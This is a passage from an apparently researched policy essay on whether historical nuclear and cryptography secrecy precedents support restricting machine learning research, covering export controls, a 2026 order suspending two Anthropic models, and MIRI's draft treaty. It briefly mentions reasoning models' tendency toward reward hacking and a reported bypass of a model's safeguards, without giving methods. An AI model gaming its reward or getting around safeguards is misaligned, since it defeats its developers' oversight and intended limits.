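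The war also disrupted research in other ways, and many chemists went to work on weapons. But the results held when the researchers left out chemists, and when they allowed for changes that affected a whole field on one side of the war. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that deaths did not explain the decline. The main doubt is how well the case represents secrecy, because scientists lost access to foreign journals, colleagues and conferences all at once, while a classification rule usually removes particular results from an otherwise open literature.

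The finding about the best papers is still relevant to selective secrecy. Gregory Breit's committee withheld only a few nuclear papers in 1940 and 1941, but they included the discovery of plutonium. If progress depends heavily on a few outstanding results, withholding only those can do a field considerable harm, though it would also deprive an adversary of the most valuable work.

### What the estimates can support

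| Study | What people could not share | For how long | What the researchers counted | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Inventions useful in war | Up to about five years | Citations by later patents | Secret patents of 1945 nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those of 1940, among owners without OSRD contracts |
| De Rassenfosse and colleagues | Inventions sensitive in peacetime | At least three years | Citations of the patents they built on | 29–41% fewer during secrecy |
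| Iaria and colleagues | Most new research between two groups of countries | About 12 years | Papers in leading journals | About 30% fewer by US biochemists, relative to US biologists |

The percentages in the last column can't be ranked because they measure different things. Gross compared longer secrecy with shorter secrecy, while de Rassenfosse and colleagues compared secrecy with publication. The third figure describes what scientists produced after losing access to other people's work. But all three studies found effects in the same direction despite their different methods and periods, so it is hard to argue that restricting information has no effect on later research.

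The studies measure losses in particular lines of work, which may be larger than a country's overall loss because an engineer who never saw a secret radar patent may have invented something else. Gross notes that the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total effect on American invention may have been limited. He could not test this because he had no comparable unaffected fields.

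Nobody appears to have estimated the net effect of secrecy on nuclear physics. Gross's results suggest that the loss could be larger than the one he measured, because nuclear secrecy lasted much longer, or smaller, because cleared scientists could read one another's secret reports. Wartime contractors had similar access and showed no measurable loss. A study of patents would miss most of the work of university physicists without clearances.

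Cryptography has no such estimate either. Neither nuclear reactions nor cryptography is among the 25 most common technical classes in de Rassenfosse and colleagues' matched sample. The secrecy orders against academic cryptographers in the late 1970s lasted only months, and the export controls of the 1990s mainly restricted software, which these studies do not count. The studies also do not cover the research-security rules that the United States has introduced since 2021. The National Science Foundation decided on its ban only in July 2026, so its effect on published papers will not be clear for years.

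These studies also don't estimate the value of the delay that secrecy caused an enemy. Gross could show that technical terms stayed out of American books, but not whether German or Japanese engineers would have used them.

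## Proposals and rules restricting machine learning research, 2019 to 2026

Machine learning has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, and its researchers, like the physicists of 1939, began by restricting themselves. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fairly plausibly. It published a paper on the method but withheld the full model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version at first, larger versions over the next few months, and the full model in November.

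Companies now often hold back the research as well, partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI left GPT-4's size and training method out of its 2023 technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) compared the computation used to train notable recent models, but had confident estimates for only some because public data were lacking. They also could not find out how many technical staff had worked on the models of OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and xAI. Secrecy about a training method can both protect a company's lead and keep the method from people who would misuse it, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more.

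### Controls on weights, access and chips

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Published weights were exempt, following the older principle that export rules do not cover public information.

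The control on weights never took practical effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, which presumably ended the control on weights as well.

The replacement, in force since November 19, 2026, covers computing power. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that licenses such exports, the rule should stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS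 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers software and technical information associated with the chips, so it is a greater concern for engineers who work on chips than for those who work on algorithms.

An order to a single company came closer to restricting researchers. On June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees, and that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in tasks such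 as finding software vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The order worked much like a deemed export rule, since it treated a foreign colleague in California as if she were abroad. It also affected Americans, as the encryption controls of the 1990s had when they led companies to sell weak products to everyone. The order lasted only 18 days, until the Commerce Department ended it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

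Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that the government was now licensing models in practice, although the president's executive order that month had called its testing scheme voluntary. He added, as quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, that OpenAI also appeared to have limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Lawyers had made similar complaints about nuclear secrecy in 1957. By August the administration had completed a framework for companies to voluntarily submit models to the government before release, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*.

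These measures restrict models, chips and access to them, but none forbids publishing a paper on machine learning. The general limits on collaboration with listed foreign institutions, which also apply to other sciences, probably affect academics in the field more.

### Andreessen's claim that physics "went dark"

Some investors believe that officials have considered going much further. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen met government officials in May 2024 and called the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). That December, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had said whole branches of physics "went dark" in the Cold War and stopped advancing, and that the government could do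 the same to the mathematics behind AI. In a January 2025 interview that Mind Matters quotes, he said officials had told him that "we classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War" and would do it again for mathematics or AI if necessary.

Horowitz recalled a narrower remark in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He said he told a White House official that AI is mathematics, so restricting models would mean outlawing mathematics. He said the official replied that the government could do that, because "we did that in the ‘40s around nuclear physics", and that some of it was still classified.

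Horowitz did not name the official. In July 2024 the two investors had listed Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, among the people they had met, but that does not establish who made the remark. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has disputed Andreessen's description of the administration's AI meetings. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed the description with the word "True", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, but his endorsement adds little because he did not serve in the Biden administration. Both investors were recalling a conversation months or years later, and they had a financial interest in keeping AI unregulated.

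The remark that Horowitz remembers is historically accurate. Congress made nuclear research secret by subject in 1946, and weapon designs, most enrichment technology and parts of laser fusion are still classified. Andreessen's version is also partly right, because people without a clearance could see almost none of the research on reactor physics before 1955 or on magnetic fusion before 1958.

But these subjects kept advancing. The government classified them because it wanted results, and it paid thousands of cleared scientists to produce reactors, enrichment plants and hydrogen bombs. Centrifuge research, which has been secret since about 1960, led to an industry that now supplies much of the world's reactor fuel. Neighbouring fields such as accelerator physics stayed open.

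The argument that a successful secret leaves no trace is a weak defense of Andreessen's account, because a whole branch of physics is much harder to hide than a single result. IBM and the NSA hid differential cryptanalysis for at least 16 years, but specialists in a branch of physics would notice when its papers stopped, as Georgy Flerov did in 1942.

Horowitz suggested that classification might explain why fundamental physics has made so little progress since the era of Einstein and von Neumann. There is no good evidence for this. Particle physics, which studies the most basic laws, has been largely open since the late 1940s, and physicists in other countries would have had decades to rediscover anything the Americans hid. Horowitz also said that nuclear secrecy achieved nothing, since the Soviet Union copied the bomb "part for part". Soviet spies did obtain the essentials of the plutonium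 bomb, but the Soviet builders seldom had full American details.

Cryptography is a closer precedent for restricting mathematics, and it gives little reason to share the official's confidence. The NSA never got legal power to block cryptographic papers and had to settle for voluntary review. Classifying AI mathematics today would pose a similar problem, because ordinary classification does not cover work done independently of the government, and most AI research is private or academic. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, which the courts might strike down.

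### AI models as Restricted Data

The born secret doctrine might still apply to some AI models. A model trained on public physics papers could combine them into a new and correct idea about weapon design, as Howard Morland did for The Progressive. Zhang and Henderson argue that this idea could be Restricted Data, and that a company could break the law by letting the model output it to a user. If officials suspected this, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to help examine the model's outputs.

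Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves could be born secret if users could extract the information from them. They see this as a bigger problem for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers and can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. The developer of an open model can't reliably stop users from removing such filters, and can't recall the weights after publishing them.

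A prosecutor would still have to show that the company intended harm or had reason to expect it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own warnings could count against it. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in October 2024 that models were getting substantially closer to posing real nuclear, biological and chemical risks.

This is the weakest part of their argument. A general warning about future models does not show that a company knew a particular answer contained a weapon secret. If courts treated such warnings as proof of intent, companies would also have good reason to stop testing for nuclear risks or to withhold their findings.

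They also overstate the case law in seeing a "high chance" of liability for a model that merely combines public sources. They acknowledge that the Progressive ruling does not bind other courts, and Judge Warren left open whether a compilation of entirely public facts could be secret. Their distinction between open and closed models also has little clear basis in the Act. A filter may prevent a closed model from disclosing a secret, but it doesn't change what the weights contain. On a strict reading, Restricted Data are secret wherever they exist, so the company would already possess secret data.

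A model may produce a bomb design that is wrong, and only someone with a clearance could check it. If officials then ordered the company to remove the design, they would confirm that it was right, as they did by suing The Progressive. Zhang and Henderson do not identify any model that has revealed Restricted Data. Their most useful proposal is that the government publish thresholds and a clear procedure for testing models, because informal conversations may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also ask whether governments should concentrate on later stages of bomb-making if AI makes the information widely available.

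In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have held developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties, including with nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it, but Zhang and Henderson think federal nuclear law might have overridden some of its provisions even if he had signed it.

### The treaty drafted at MIRI

Scher and his colleagues would restrict much more than nuclear information. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their November 2025 draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

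The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the American threshold for weights in 2025, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* compares this limit to the computers of a well-funded university laboratory.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on computation would fail without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the monitoring threshold, so anyone could train it without permission. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer,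 the design behind current language models, alone saved as much computation as about two years of typical progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. Better ways of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computation it needs.
2. Methods of spreading training over many places, outside monitored facilities, or of evading the limits on computation.
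3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. An international office would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the office for review. They would prohibit banned research and could not assist or share it in any way, including by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing". Because the draft restricts improvements, professors could presumably still teach existing methods, but a seminar on a promising new training method could be illegal.

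The boundary would be hard to draw because researchers often can't tell in advance whether an idea will make training slightly or dramatically cheaper. The office would answer their questions, which is more help than William Stephens got with his manuscript, but it could also easily change the definitions. *Article VIII*, a version on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is already broader. It covers any improvement to the efficiency of developing or using the most advanced models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

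As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the born secret doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act, deemed exports, the munitions rules on encryption, and patent secrecy orders, including hundreds on cryptography. The Act is the strongest precedent because Congress used it to put a whole subject under control in advance, including private work. They acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved, and conclude that a treaty would need an agency to decide day to day which research is restricted. But the Act mainly restricted what physicists could tell each other. A physicist who needed no reactor or fissionable material could work without a licence, whereas the treaty would forbid some research even if the scientist told nobody about it.

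The cryptography precedents are weaker. While the munitions rules covered cryptography, Americans could use any cipher they liked, and academic cryptography grew. Export controls continued after 1996 under the Commerce Department. These facts contradict the claim by Scher and colleagues that the munitions rules prevented wider private development and use of cryptography until 1996. The best-known secrecy orders against academic cryptographers were withdrawn within months.

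The paper also draws on a gentler model from the 1990s, an international centre that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. It notes that the treaty could leave some technical experts unemployed. It proposes combining such incentives with penalties that "may need to be severe". A footnote suggests that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

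To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on neighbouring ones. Governments could track these researchers' employment and, under Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, their whereabouts. They could also place auditors in high-risk organisations. The number of people monitored would depend on how broadly officials defined a neighbouring topic. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, but that around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

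They think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. One of their main reasons for restricting research is that a few people might succeed in developing another kind of AI on ordinary computers, which would be much harder to detect.

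## What the cases suggest restricting machine learning research would cost

Scher and colleagues hope that the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would cause "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", though they expect the rules to be fairly broad within AI. Nuclear history gives this hope some support, since accelerator physics flourished alongside a secret weapons programme, partly because officials could tell the two apart and published lists of safe subjects. Officials would find it harder to make this distinction in machine learning, because engineers use many of the same methods to train a chatbot and a weather model.

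### Five papers and one ban

Suppose a law bans research that makes frontier models more capable or efficient. A narrow reading, close to the MIRI draft, covers only papers whose main result is a large improvement in training general-purpose models. A broad reading covers any result that engineers could use to make such models better or cheaper, whatever the author intended. Five common kinds of paper show how much the law's scope depends on the reading.

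An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. A better one reaches the same performance with less computation, so either reading would cover an optimiser that saves much computation. But academics usually test optimisers on small models, and the savings may not carry over to large ones. Only a large training run could show whether the narrow ban applied, and the treaty would forbid or closely monitor that run.

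Interpretability methods help researchers work out what happens inside a model. "Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks" is an example from *iclr 2026*, a dataset of papers from a leading machine learning conference. The narrow ban would allow such work because it doesn't aim to make models more capable. The broad ban might apply, though, because engineers who know which parts of a model produce a behaviour may be able to strengthen those parts.

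Protein models predict or design the shapes of proteins, work that won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The MIRI draft explicitly permits drug discovery and similar applications. Even a broad ban would usually allow papers on protein models, unless they introduced a model design that also worked for language.

A compression method shrinks a trained model, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, so that it can run on a phone. A company could also use it to run a frontier model for more customers at the same cost, though it does not make training cheaper. The draft's list of restricted research covers algorithms only for training, but the commentary says a ban would also need to cover better ways of running models.

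The last example is a statistical theorem about how quickly prediction errors shrink as data accumulate. It involves no AI model, but an engineer might later use it to decide how much data to buy for one.

| Paper | Narrow ban | Broad ban | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Covers it if the saving is large | Covers it | Whether the saving holds for very large models |
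| Interpretability method | Allows it | Doubtful | Whether engineers could use it to improve a model |
| Protein model | Allows it | Usually allows it | Whether the design works for other tasks |
| Compression for phones | Doubtful | Covers it | Whether "efficient" includes running a model |
| Statistical theorem | Allows it | Doubtful | Uses that nobody may have thought of yet |

Under the MIRI draft, an international office would settle doubtful cases, and national agencies would take reports from researchers who made a restricted discovery by accident. In practice, the author would decide first, and then perhaps a supervisor or a university lawyer.

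The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers is only limited evidence that a similar review would work for machine learning, because cryptographers were writing fewer than 100 papers a year. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science in 2024. Spending an hour on each would take about 140 full-time reviewers. A government could afford that, but it would struggle to find enough people who understood the papers and had no stake in the companies affected.

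### Lost results, unnoticed errors and caution

The best-supported harm is the loss of later work that would have built on a restricted result. The studies of secret patents and of science after 1914 all found this loss, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size in machine learning is uncertain because those studies counted patents or papers in very different fields. Gross found no measurable loss among wartime contractors, who could share some secrets with one another. A rule that let approved laboratories exchange results might therefore reduce later work much less at those laboratories than elsewhere.

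The evidence that secrecy lets errors survive is weaker. The 1990 reviewers of the laser fusion programme believed that secrecy had deprived it of useful critics, but they named no discovery that secrecy had delayed. Machine learning companies already withhold many details of their training methods. A ban on publication would worsen this problem most if it also stopped academics from publishing tests of the companies' claims.

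The evidence on whether restrictions make researchers more cautious is mixed. Daniel Bernstein spent hundreds of hours trying to understand the encryption rules and avoided some work because of them, but the field of cryptography kept growing. Machine learning researchers would probably be most cautious about work like the papers marked "doubtful" in the table. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic needs to know whether it will still be allowed in several years, but the office in the MIRI draft could change its definitions at any time.

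### What other sciences take from machine learning

Machine learning is now common in other sciences, though the figures vary with what researchers count. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the number of *Nature* journal papers that refer to AI grew more than seventy-fold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, or 6.8 per cent of those sciences' output. The share was highest in Earth science, at 8.8 per cent.

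In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) used a language model to read the abstracts of scholarly works and separate those that used AI as a research method from those that only mentioned it. Among works from 2024 that reported any method, the share using AI was 10.7 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4 per cent in the life sciences, 3.8 per cent in the health sciences and 2.8 per cent in the social sciences and humanities. These figures are probably too low, because abstracts leave out details. When the researchers checked about 348,000 articles from one journal, they found AI methods in 7.6 per cent of the full texts but only 2.1 per cent of the abstracts.

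Far fewer scientists depend on models close to the frontier. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) found that only about 1 per cent of publications used foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Many scientists were using models three to six years old, and they tended to choose small ones. If a halt left existing models available, most of these scientists could keep upgrading for years. But more than a third of linguistics papers used foundation models, and the use of models with restricted access was growing quickly across the sciences.

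Other sciences would probably lose more over a longer period. After 1914, output fell most among the scientists who had relied most on foreign research. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that papers using AI cite computer science more than other papers do. They also found that these papers concentrate on a few topics and that journals in most fields retract them more often, so a count of lost papers could overstate the lost knowledge.

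The treaty's restrictions on chips could do more damage outside AI than its restrictions on algorithms. The treaty would restrict advances in manufacturing AI chips, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the same processes are also used to make smartphone chips. It would be hard to allow an improvement to those processes for smartphone chips while forbidding it for AI chips.

A ban on publishing AI research would fall mainly on universities. In 2024 academics produced 68.1 per cent of AI publications whose authors' affiliations Stanford HAI could identify, while government bodies produced 12.4 per cent and companies 11.5 per cent. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024, even as their share of notable new models grew. Controls on papers alone would therefore mainly restrict people who do not build frontier models. To reach the companies that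 do, lawmakers would also have to control unpublished work.

### Safety and security research

Research on making AI safe uses many of the same models and methods as research on making it more capable. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, by a forum user called root, sorted nearly 20,000 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). About 7.7 per cent were mainly about fairness, safety or alignment, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Root also reported that over 70 per cent of the submissions on reinforcement learning, alignment and safety involved large language models.

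This is weak evidence that safety researchers need the most advanced models. The figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and the language model in a paper may be small and several years old. Much interpretability research needs only a model whose weights anyone can examine. Access to the newest models matters more when the fault being studied appears only in capable ones. Scher and colleagues note that models trained to reason at length are especially prone to "reward hacking", or finding unintended ways to earn a high score. Researchers could not have studied this properly on a model too weak to do it.

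Security researchers have an even stronger need to test the systems people use. The clearest historical case is the Japanese cipher FEAL, whose designers left it open to an attack that IBM and the NSA were keeping secret. If a government classified a method of getting past a model's safeguards, developers without clearances could leave their models open to it because they didn't know it existed. One cipher can't show how often this would happen, but the same mechanism would apply to models.

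Supporters of a halt reply that it would reduce the need for access to frontier models. If nobody trained more capable models, safety researchers would have years to study the existing ones instead of starting again with each release. Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep using those models, and suggest that the restrictions might be lifted only once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years. They also doubt that developers could safely rely on more advanced AI to do this research, since a system capable enough to help might be dangerous.

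This reply is persuasive if today's models resemble dangerous future ones closely enough for the lessons to apply to both. If they don't, researchers could spend a decade becoming expert in the wrong systems. Exemptions could help, and the draft could include them in its category of "controlled" research. But an exemption based on a paper's purpose would be easy to abuse. Root describes reinforcement learning as a way both to align language models and to improve their reasoning, so a company could honestly present the same experiment as work on either. An exemption for named laboratories would be easier to enforce, but it would exclude independent critics, which the laser fusion programme lacked.

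### Relocation, duplication and insiders

Research would move abroad only if another country allowed it and had the money and computers to support it. The 1990s provide moderate evidence of this risk, since foreign firms filled some of the gap that American encryption rules left, although few existing American teams seem to have moved. If the United States alone restricted research, other countries would still allow it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it globally.

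Duplication requires several groups to work on the same problem without seeing one another's results, as the three secret fusion programmes did with the pinch. A secrecy rule would create the same conditions in machine learning, though companies that hide their methods from competitors probably duplicate a good deal of work already. An effective ban on the research itself would end the duplication, because no groups would be working on the same problems.

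When a government lets some people continue their research and shuts others out, the insiders gain an advantage. The experiences of KMS Fusion and of engineers excluded from secret reactor work strongly support this. The same could happen if officials licensed frontier machine learning research to a few companies with secure buildings and cleared staff. Those companies might welcome the rule, as Silex had reasons to accept the classification of its laser process.

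### A rough estimate

Nobody has measured what such a ban would cost, but a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on:

papers lost = AI papers a year × share the ban covers × share of their value lost × years

There were 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Stanford HAI's software labelled about 34,000 of them, or 13 per cent, as work on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. If two in five of those papers offered much better ways to train general-purpose models, a ban limited to such work would cover about 5 per cent of AI publications.

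PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) suggests that a broad ban would cover about 40 per cent of machine learning research. It found signs of work on language models or other foundation models in 41.8 per cent of the conference's posters. This figure may be too high, because ICLR probably attracts more of this work than AI journals do. But a broad ban could also cover research on optimisers and theorems that never mentions language models.

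The share of value lost is a guess. The five-year ban in this calculation would stop all the papers it covered, but their authors would write others instead, which are assumed to be worth half as much. The patent studies can't be used to estimate this share, because they cover inventions that people made and then kept secret.

| | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers a year | 258,000 | 258,000 |
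| Share the ban covers | 5% | 40% |
| Share of their value lost | 50% | 50% |
| Years | 5 | 5 |
| Loss in papers | About 32,000 | 258,000 |
| Loss as output of the whole field | About 6 weeks | 1 year |

The estimated loss depends most on how much research the ban covers. Replacing the narrow ban with the broad one multiplies the loss by eight, whereas raising the share of value lost from a quarter to the whole, or extending the ban from five years to 20, would multiply it by four. A narrow ban lasting 20 years would therefore cause half the loss of a broad one lasting five. If the field kept growing at 6.3 per cent a year, as it did in 2024, the loss from either five-year ban would be about 13 per cent larger.

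Uncertainty about what a ban covers could matter as much as what it covers. If cautious researchers abandoned another 10 per cent of AI papers that the narrow ban allowed, and the same share of their value was lost as for the banned papers, the total loss would triple. Clear and stable definitions could therefore save more research than a shorter ban.

The calculation treats all papers as equally valuable, so it probably understates the losses from the narrow ban. That ban would target the largest advances, and the study of science after 1914 found that losing access to the best work did the most harm. The estimate also leaves out losses in other sciences and the value of products that nobody would build.

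### The argument from catastrophic risk

People who expect superintelligent AI to threaten human survival consider even a lost year of research a small loss by comparison. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry already takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a world of eight billion, a ban that reduced the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about eight million lives on average, and far more if future generations are counted.

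The 10 per cent figure comes from expert opinion, which is divided. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure. But even a much smaller risk could justify a large sacrifice, so disagreement about the number does not refute the argument.

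It is harder to estimate how much of the risk a research ban would remove. In the Progressive case, Judge Warren gave little weight to the likelihood of disaster. The argument for restricting AI research has a similar weakness if its supporters multiply an enormous harm by an assumed reduction in risk. A ban could also increase the risk by weakening safety research or moving frontier work to a less careful country.

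Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open how broad the ban should be. The relevant benefit is the extra safety from restricting research once limits on computing power are in place. Scher and colleagues say those limits would weaken as algorithms improved, by a factor of three each year on the estimate they use. After two years, governments could compensate by lowering the computing threshold to a ninth of its original level. After ten, they would have to lower it almost 60,000-fold, which would mean monitoring ordinary computers. The case for restricting research is therefore much stronger during a long halt than during a short one, although a sudden breakthrough could undermine either halt.

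The argument also doesn't settle when the ban should end. A badly chosen condition for lifting it can be counterproductive. Under Britain's 1950 rule for fusion research, for example, progress would only have prolonged the secrecy. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence. Researchers might struggle to reach that consensus without building the systems the treaty forbids, and officials who feared extinction would have little reason to lift the ban while any doubt remained.

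## Where nuclear and cryptography precedents fail as guides to machine learning

People on both sides of the debate over restricting AI research cite nuclear physics and cryptography as precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. But machine learning differs from both fields in ways that change how much harm a restriction would do and how well it would work, and the differences do not all favour one side.

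### Keeping a lead or stopping everyone

The United States classified nuclear research so that it could keep building weapons while its rivals fell behind. MIRI's draft treaty would instead stop everyone from doing the restricted machine learning research. Such a ban would sacrifice more than the nuclear precedent suggests, because nobody would get the forbidden results, even in secret.

It is less clear how this affects whether a restriction works. A government that wants a lead needs to keep its secrets for only a few years, whereas a ban on superintelligence fails if a single group anywhere builds it. But spies can't steal a result that nobody has found. Klaus Fuchs could describe the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence only because Los Alamos was building one.

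Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, also pointed out that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its opponents, whereas a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill them too. A government that believed this would have its own reason to comply with the treaty. Scher conceded that AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous, and a government that doubted the danger would see superintelligence only as an advantage its rivals had agreed to give up.

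The closest nuclear precedent for stopping everyone is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946 and the Soviet Union rejected. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to another, the plan failed because of the developing Cold War, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. If secrecy did contribute, a government that hid its AI research to stay ahead could find it harder to negotiate a halt later.

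### A large field that companies pay for

Gregory Breit could control most American fission papers in 1940 with a small committee and a few editors, and the NSA dealt with only a few dozen academic cryptographers. Machine learning has tens of thousands of researchers, and companies pay for most of the expensive work. A broad restriction would therefore affect far more people than in either earlier case. It would also be less effective, because more outsiders could rediscover whatever officials withheld.

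The Atomic Energy Commission restricted reactor physics but spent generously on open research in related fields, which probably reduced the harm from its restrictions. A government that only forbade some AI research would not provide such funding.

Companies would also have more to lose from a restriction, so they would resist it harder. Scher made a comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He put the market for those chemicals at about $10 billion and the stock market value of the chip designer Nvidia at $4 trillion. The two figures aren't really comparable, since a share price reflects many years of expected profits, but the gap is so wide that he is surely right that companies have more at stake now.

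Few companies do frontier training, and they already keep many of their methods secret. A rule that banned publishing only those methods would therefore burden them little. In this respect, a narrow rule could do less harm than the nuclear precedent suggests.

### Recognising a dangerous result

Congress could make nuclear knowledge secret by subject because bomb design and uranium enrichment are fairly distinct from the rest of physics. Even so, McMillan and Abelson missed the importance of their own neptunium result, as the NSA did with the proposal that led to RSA.

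In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and few uses, whereas military and civilian AI systems are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance with watermarks or distinct hardware. That might work for finished systems, but research results such as theorems can't be watermarked. Restrictions on machine learning research are therefore more burdensome and less effective than the nuclear precedent suggests, and cryptography is the better guide.

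Machine learning also lacks an obvious threshold. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against copying nuclear controls because a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude weapon transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Scher also thinks nobody knows where the line is, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the sensible thing is to brake early.

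Sources disagree about whether AI development has a cliff, a point at which models suddenly become dangerous. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage but calls the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Limiting research early gives up useful work for very little if there is no cliff, but a late limit is useless if there is one. Nuclear history can't settle this because physicists could estimate what a chain reaction would do before anyone had built a bomb, whereas AI developers have no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous.

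### Uranium, chips and software

A bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to make, whereas encryption needs no material that a government can lock up. Frontier training falls in between because it requires thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI chips. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of a machine this process requires, and two or three companies dominate the supply of specialised memory.

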